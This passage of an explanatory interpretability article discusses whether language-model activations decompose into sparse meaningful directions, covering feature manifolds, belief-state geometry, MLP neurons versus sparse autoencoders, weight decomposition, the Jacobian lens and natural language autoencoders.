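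Removing the six dimensions raised the prediction loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Another experiment used a text with a 50-character line limit that stopped at character 42, just before "aluminum." The word and its full stop needed ten characters and only eight remained, so the model broke the line. Replacing the count within the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line.

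A single direction would store the count poorly, because the largest of 150 values would have to be extremely far from the smallest to keep them all distinguishable. Giving each value its own direction would use too much space. The curve also lets an attention head compare the current count with the line width. The head rotates one curve relative to the other so that a count lines up with a width slightly larger than itself. This raises the cosine similarity between the best-aligned directions for counts and widths from about 0.25 to nearly 1. A single direction can't be aligned this way, because a linear operation can only stretch or shift the values along it.

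The description in terms of ten latents is also valid. Gurnee and colleagues found the mechanism by following latents in an attribution graph, and similar latents appeared in dictionaries of other sizes. But this description needs a separate interaction for each pair of ranges, while the geometric description needs only a single rotation. They call this extra complexity a "complexity tax". This difference is reasonable evidence that the whole curve is a more natural unit of this computation than any of its ten pieces.

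### Probabilities over hidden states

A third kind of structure follows from prediction itself. Suppose a process has hidden states that determine which tokens it produces. Even a predictor that knows the process perfectly can't observe the current state, so it has to keep a probability for each possible state and update these after every token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this list of probabilities a belief state. If η_i is the current probability of state i, the new probability of state j after token x is

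η′_j = Σ_i η_i·T_ij(x) / Σ_i Σ_k η_i·T_ik(x)

where T_ij(x) is the chance that state i produces x and moves to state j.

One of their examples is a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. It has three states, in which the next digit is certain to be 0, certain to be 1, or random.

| Digits seen | "Next is 0" | "Next is 1" | "Next is random" | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
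| None | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The first and last rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for later digits. After 0, 1 and a random digit, the next digit must be 0. A model that merged the two rows would therefore make worse predictions one step later, so next-token training favors models that represent them separately.

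With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, or more generally a simplex, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to map the residual stream to the correct beliefs. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle, and the same fractal gradually emerged during training in a plane of the model's 64-dimensional final vectors. When the experimenters shuffled which belief was paired with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

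In a second process, several beliefs share the same next-token prediction. Distances between beliefs recovered from all layers together matched the true distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. No single layer contained the full geometry, so an SAE trained on one layer would have missed part of it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that in Mess3 models the vectors between the attention step and the MLP form a different fractal, so an SAE's position within a layer matters too.

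These beliefs are linear, since each corner of the simplex can have its own direction, but they conflict with sparsity when the predictor is uncertain. If it has no idea which of 1,000 states is current, all 1,000 coefficients are nonzero. (The coefficients here are probabilities, whereas the softmax derivation gives log-probabilities.) The vector is sparse only once the text has ruled out most of the states. This may well be the usual case in ordinary prose, but it has to be checked.

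Shai and colleagues' processes had only three to five hidden states. They note that language would need more dimensions than a residual stream has, so a language model would have to compress its beliefs. They didn't test whether their models use the beliefs. Jerpelea (2026) tested somewhat more realistic text in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Jerpelea had Gemma 2 2B write ordinary documents while steering it along one of eight SAE directions arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the direction switched to one of its two neighbours. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on the resulting 102 million tokens partly tracked the hidden direction. Its R² with the ideal belief was 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random.

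The eight states also formed a ring in the model, but only weakly. A plane with the states in the correct circular order explained 38 percent of the variance between their average vectors, more than any of the 2,519 other orders. However, the average over all orders must be two sevenths, or about 29 percent, so most of the 38 percent would be expected even without a ring.

Evidence from existing language models is weaker. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) grouped SAE latents from Gemma 2 9B and found 13 groups whose combined output resembled a simplex. In five of them, position in the simplex predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single latent, which was not true of any of the three random groups tested. This test favours the simplex because it compares several coordinates with a single latent. Steering with the random groups also worked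 about as well as steering with most of the real ones. When Gupta and colleagues used prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector moved inwards near one day's position rather than to the midpoint between the two.

### Meaning that builds up over a text

Belief states change with every token, but standard SAE training treats each activation vector as a separate example, so shuffling the vectors in the training data would leave the loss unchanged. In Jerpelea's text, the same state usually lasts for many tokens, and a topic such as tennis may last for pages. The training loss does not reward an SAE for keeping a topic latent active throughout, and the SAE may use latents for details of individual tokens instead.

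The objection has limits, because the language model has already combined the context into each vector, so a context latent can be found from one vector at a time. Gupta and colleagues' experiment with web text shows how much the context can contribute. The vectors for any one weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius. When the researchers put each of the seven days after the same preceding words and subtracted the average of the seven vectors, the scatter fell to 0.23. Most of the scatter therefore came from a shift that the context gave to all seven days alike.

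Nothing in an ordinary SAE favors separating such slow components from fast ones. Bhalla and colleagues point to newer methods that build temporal information into dictionary learning and recover more of the components that persist over time. If these methods describe the same vectors better, the problem would be that ordinary SAEs treat tokens separately, and the vectors might still be sparse sums.

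### Strong and weak versions of the claim

For the claim as a whole, the strong version is that activation vectors are entirely sparse sums of single meaningful directions, and the weak version is that much of their content has this form. Engels and colleagues reject the strong version but keep the idea of a sparse sum, replacing each direction with a small space:

x ≈ V_1·f_1 + V_2·f_2 + ... + V_M·f_M

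Each V_i is now a matrix with a few columns, and f_i is a short list of numbers instead of one coefficient. For the month circle, V_i would have two columns and f_i would be the coordinates of a point on the circle. If every V_i has one column, the formula is the same as the original.

Latents tile the character-count curve accurately, so a defender of the strong version could argue that the original formula still holds. It does hold for reconstruction, but it is much less convincing as an account of the parts the model computes with, because the attention head rotates the whole curve at once.

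One can keep existing dictionaries and treat groups of latents as the units, but the groups are hard to find. In the dictionary with four month latents, January is at right angles to April and opposite to July, so searching for similar directions would not reveal that they belong together. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents tend to be active together or exclude each other, after accounting for how often each one is active and for its links to other latents. On three known manifolds, this method separated the groups clearly, while similarity of direction did not. It also found a group they had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still call the approach a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups.

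Larger units also make the claim easier to satisfy. A single group with as many dimensions as the activation vector would reconstruct every activation without explaining any of them, so groups must be small and pass the same tests of meaning and use as single latents. Bhalla and colleagues report that different SAEs agree closely on positions along a known manifold even when their individual latents don't match. Part of that agreement is guaranteed, since any accurate reconstruction preserves the manifold's shape.

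The known components that single directions do not capture mostly represent calendars, numbers, positions, colours and other ordered quantities. Engels and colleagues were unsure why they found so few interpretable groups. Multidimensional components may be rare, or most may have more than two dimensions and be hard to recognise in a plot.

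## Whether the model's own neurons are already the components

The dictionaries described so far come from a second network that researchers train on the model's vectors. Researchers can decompose an MLP layer's output without a second network, because the output is already a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each neuron.

### The dictionary inside an MLP layer

An MLP layer reads the residual stream and computes one number for each of its N neurons, h_1 to h_N. It then multiplies this list by a matrix. This is the same as adding up the matrix's columns, each weighted by one number from the list. Apart from a constant that some models include, the layer adds

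h_1·w_1 + h_2·w_2 + ... + h_N·w_N

to the residual stream, where w_j is column j. The columns are the same for every text and the activations vary with the text, as in a learned dictionary. N is usually several times the number of dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. Unlike an SAE, this dictionary reproduces the layer's output exactly. That doesn't make it sparse or meaningful.

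Most recent language models have gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. A gated neuron reads the incoming vector x along two directions, g and u, and typically computes

h = SiLU(g·x) · (u·x)

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into small negative ones.

| g·x | u·x | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
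| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

A negative activation subtracts the neuron's direction instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the four sign combinations can have quite different functions. Researchers therefore often describe the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and call them its poles. An SAE would need two latents with opposite directions to replace one such neuron.

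The rotation argument applies to the residual stream's coordinates but not to neurons, so the residual stream has no such ready-made units. One can still write a residual stream vector exactly as the sum of the token's embedding, the outputs of the attention heads, and a term for every neuron in every earlier layer. But this sum can have hundreds of thousands of terms, and the attention outputs don't come from neurons. Later layers also receive only the total, so they may well read it along directions that match no single neuron.

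### Why researchers gave up on neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists three observations that turned researchers away from neurons. Single neurons activate on several unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Neurons also rated very poorly for interpretability in 2023, when the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer scored 0 and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

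The best-known example of a neuron that responds to unrelated concepts came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, which is that a network with fewer neurons than concepts could assign two unrelated concepts to one neuron because they rarely occur together. On this account, researchers who know one concept a neuron responds to can infer almost nothing about the others, and they need a second network to separate the concepts.

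### The case that neurons are already clean

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped find some of the original evidence from InceptionV1. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and others misread it, and he blames weak tools and faults in the network's design. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99 to 100 percent were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

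According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, the cat-and-car neuron also has a simpler explanation. It responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

InceptionV1 classifies images, so these findings don't concern next-token prediction. For language models, Cammarata roughly estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. By the same estimates, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

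The estimates depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization. It explains how the neuron came to respond to all three, but you still can't tell which one is in the text just from seeing that the neuron is active. A shared history makes the neuron's range of meanings easier to predict than an arbitrary mixture would be, but it doesn't give the neuron a single meaning.

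A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Cammarata says that looking at weaker activations mostly adds related meanings, and he warns against treating any overall score as precise. Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, took weak activations into account when they arrived at their low ratings.

The news report also quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because researchers could name what each neuron responds to and still be far from explaining how millions of neurons work together.

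### How many neurons a token needs

If weak activations hardly affect the predictions, there is good reason to ignore them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion study, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. At each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the prediction loss by 2.9 percent.

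A 2.9 percent rise in loss is small for a change to every layer, given that Paulo and colleagues' sparse replacements for a single MLP block in a small Pythia model raised its loss by 0.7 to 1.2 percent. But it isn't negligible. It would raise a loss of 2.0 to about 2.06. On the invented scale used earlier, where training with a tenth of the compute raises the loss by 0.2, this would be like losing nearly half the training compute.

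In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), an outside group, inneratom-ai, repeated the measurement on 23 open models and disputed the conclusion. The group measured how many neurons each model must keep on a token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In Gemma 3, the share kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold because the largest model has many more neurons. The next table gives the counts for models without experts.

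| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. Its residual stream has 5,376 dimensions. A sum with almost as many terms as the vector has dimensions is hardly sparse in the sense of the original claim. SAEs for the same models use between 10 and 150 latents, but their short sums only approximate the vector, so the counts aren't directly comparable. Keeping the strongest neurons is also a crude rule, since a strong activation may have little effect on the output, and a better rule might need fewer neurons.

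The Goodfire figure also excludes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. The experimenters did not remove any of its neurons, and when inneratom-ai counted them, the share of active neurons kept rose from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12 percent.

Neurons inside experts may also look more selective than they are because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody in the group has run this check on the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

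### Small circuits for single tasks

A narrow task can need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B, a purely pretrained model, match a verb to its subject. They used pairs such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". For each neuron, they estimated its effect on the choice of verb as

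(activation on one sentence − activation on the other) × (change in the verb scores per unit of activation)

They then kept the neurons with the largest effects, set all the others to their average activations and tested the result on new pairs.

Faithfulness and completeness measure whether such a circuit is the right one. Suppose the correct verb normally scores 4 points above the wrong one, and the gap falls to 0 when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If removing the circuit leaves a gap of 0.2, its completeness is 0.05, where 0 is perfect. Arora and colleagues came close to perfect on both scores with about 200 neurons. Circuits made of SAE latents for the same MLP layers were about the same size.

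Earlier work favoured SAEs partly because it compared latents with the coordinates of an MLP's output, which one can rotate freely, instead of with its neuron activations. Circuits made from output coordinates were about 100 times as large as those made from neuron activations. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap between neurons and SAEs by using a less noisy estimate of each neuron's effect.

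The counts of 200 and 286,000 neurons are compatible, because setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever all the test sentences have in common, including much of their grammar and the fact that a verb comes next. The rest of the model still supplies this shared information, while the 200 neurons carry the difference between singular and plural. The same is true of a circuit of SAE latents, so this experiment is good evidence that neurons work as well as latents for tracing one behaviour, but it doesn't show that 200 neurons account for a whole activation vector.

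Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that an instruction-tuned version of Llama uses to answer questions with an unstated step, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Some of these neurons convert the city to its state, and changing them changes the answer.

### What a neuron responds to and what it writes

Tigges and colleagues classify neurons mainly by what they do in circuits, and only secondarily by how similar their activating texts are. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons caused it to activate and which later ones used its output, then grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had several, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

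They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A model that received only the description could tell texts that strongly activated the neuron from random texts with 95 percent accuracy. It could also predict the activation on each token well enough to undo 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. Texts written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is a demanding test of whether a description is roughly correct.

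The 95 percent figure comes from an easier test, which used random text instead of hard negatives. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 100, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both active and inactive passages would raise about five false alarms for every correct detection.

Shone and Dunlap judged a neuron by the words its output makes more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

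They also had answers to the other two objections. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1 percent figure doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons respond to only one thing. The John neuron has a single meaning when judged by its output, but it responds to at least two kinds of input, including text about password cracking and text about Bible study. A monitor that used this neuron to detect password cracking would therefore also flag text about Bible study.

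| Neuron | Range of meanings | It has one job if |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic | The ship, and more weakly other voyages and steam engines | weak activations don't count |
| "iy" | "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" | offshoots of one meaning count together |
| John | A hacking tool and a Gospel author | only the output counts |

Each of these rules is defensible, but each makes neurons look cleaner, so a fair comparison with SAEs would apply the same rules to their latents. The best rule also depends on the purpose. testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that people want interpretability partly to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A mode too rare to affect the average loss could be the one that matters in those situations.

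Using neurons as the dictionary requires no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

### Crowding in the residual stream

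Neurons could be fairly clean even if the residual stream is in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for exactly this combination in models that are well trained and close to full capacity. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise, as errors from a crowded stream would combine with errors from crowded neurons.
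- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- A model could spend some of its neurons on correcting the errors, but this is probably not worth the cost.
- A method for decomposing the model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

The largest Gemma 3 model illustrates the second reason. Each layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, but the model's neurons, about 1.3 million across all layers, write to the same 5,376 dimensions.

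Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that a fact can correspond to a combination of neurons for related concepts. This would answer the objection that models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, since even 100 neurons form 161,700 different groups of three. A combination of meaningful neurons is still a sparse code with meaningful parts, though no single part stands for the fact.

Not all researchers who use learned dictionaries have accepted the new view of neurons. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context, and that dictionary learning deals with this. They published the paper in August, before Cammarata's essay, so it is not a reply to him.

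But their main point applies to clean neurons too. The direct effect of one component on a later one depends on the dot product between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. In a crowded stream, this dot product is rarely zero. If a tennis neuron writes (1, 0) and a chemistry neuron reads (0.1, 0.99), the weight between them is 0.1, although the neurons are unrelated. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone who read the connections straight from the weights would find many that only look like parts of a mechanism.

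If Linsefors is right, neurons could replace a learned dictionary for the output of a single MLP layer but not for the residual stream, where attention outputs and the neurons of many layers add up in one small space. A researcher still has to work out which directions in that space later layers read.

### Decomposing the weights

Linsefors's fourth reason comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits up the model's weights instead of its activation vectors. Methods of this kind typically write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

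W ≈ u_1 v_1ᵀ + u_2 v_2ᵀ + ... + u_C v_Cᵀ

On an input x, piece c outputs the direction u_c multiplied by v_c·x. The pieces are trained to add up to the original matrix, with only a few needed on any one input. The matrix that turns neuron activations into an MLP's output already has this form, with one piece per neuron, so the neurons are one possible solution. The method can also find pieces that combine several neurons or divide one.

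The advantage is that the pieces are parts of the mechanism that computes the vectors, so a piece can't merely track a pattern in the text. If a layer's neurons implemented many more mechanisms than there are neurons, we would expect VPD to find more active pieces than neurons, but it found fewer. This is moderate evidence against that at best, because the number of pieces probably depends on how strongly training favours few active pieces, much as the number of useful latents depends on an SAE's settings.

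### Directions defined by the words they promote

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds directions from their effect on the model's output, without training a dictionary. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Suppose one adds a small change δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ. The final vectors, at that position and later ones, change by approximately a matrix times δ. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 prompts of text similar to pretraining data, and called the result J_ℓ. The direction for a token y is then

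v_y = J_ℓᵀ g(y)

where g(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Moving the residual stream along v_y makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to produce y now or later.

This gives every token in the vocabulary its own labelled direction. There are more tokens than dimensions, so many different sums of these directions would produce the same vector. The researchers look for a sum with no negative coefficients and at most about 25 directions. This sum is sparse and its directions are meaningful, as in the original claim, but it never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations.

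That small part can still have a large effect. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The experimenters split the model's vector for each concept into the part that 16 J-lens directions could reproduce, typically 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same size and used each to swap one concept for another. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped the small part, and in 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. The small part has some built-in advantage, because the method selects directions that affect output words. Still, the result shows that explained variance can be a very poor guide to what matters for a particular behaviour.

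In another experiment in the same work, the model read a passage that called for an adjective and predicted "unacceptable" as the next word, but "adjective" wasn't among the top J-lens words. It appeared there when the model had to name the part of speech that would come next. The model can therefore predict a word using a grammatical property that the J-lens doesn't describe at the time. At least in its basic form, the J-lens also covers only concepts with one-token names.

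The token directions also overlap heavily. Elie's *J-space, open models*, an informal replication run largely by an AI agent, found that the directions for 4,096 common tokens effectively spanned only 200 to 600 dimensions. The directions also changed with the text used for averaging, so the choice of data affects this dictionary too.

### Describing a vector in sentences

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in text and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. This method has no fixed list of directions. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the finished systems explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

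A sentence such as "The user writes in English but is probably Russian" can express relations that a list of active latents, such as "user", "English" and "Russian", leaves out. The descriptions are also somewhat connected to what the model does next. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description for Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The experimenters changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's vector. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

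The descriptions often contain false details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text. Their general themes and the claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the system doesn't seem to rely on a hidden code in the wording.

Good reconstruction means something different here than for an SAE, because the network that rebuilds the vector starts as a copy of the model's own layers up to the one under study. If the description contained the full original text, this network could nearly reproduce the vector by processing that text again, without dividing the vector into parts. Even before the main training, when the two networks had been trained only on summaries of the text, they explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Explaining 80 percent of a vector in readable sentences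 therefore shows that much of its content can be put into words, but not that the vector is a sum of a few directions with those meanings.
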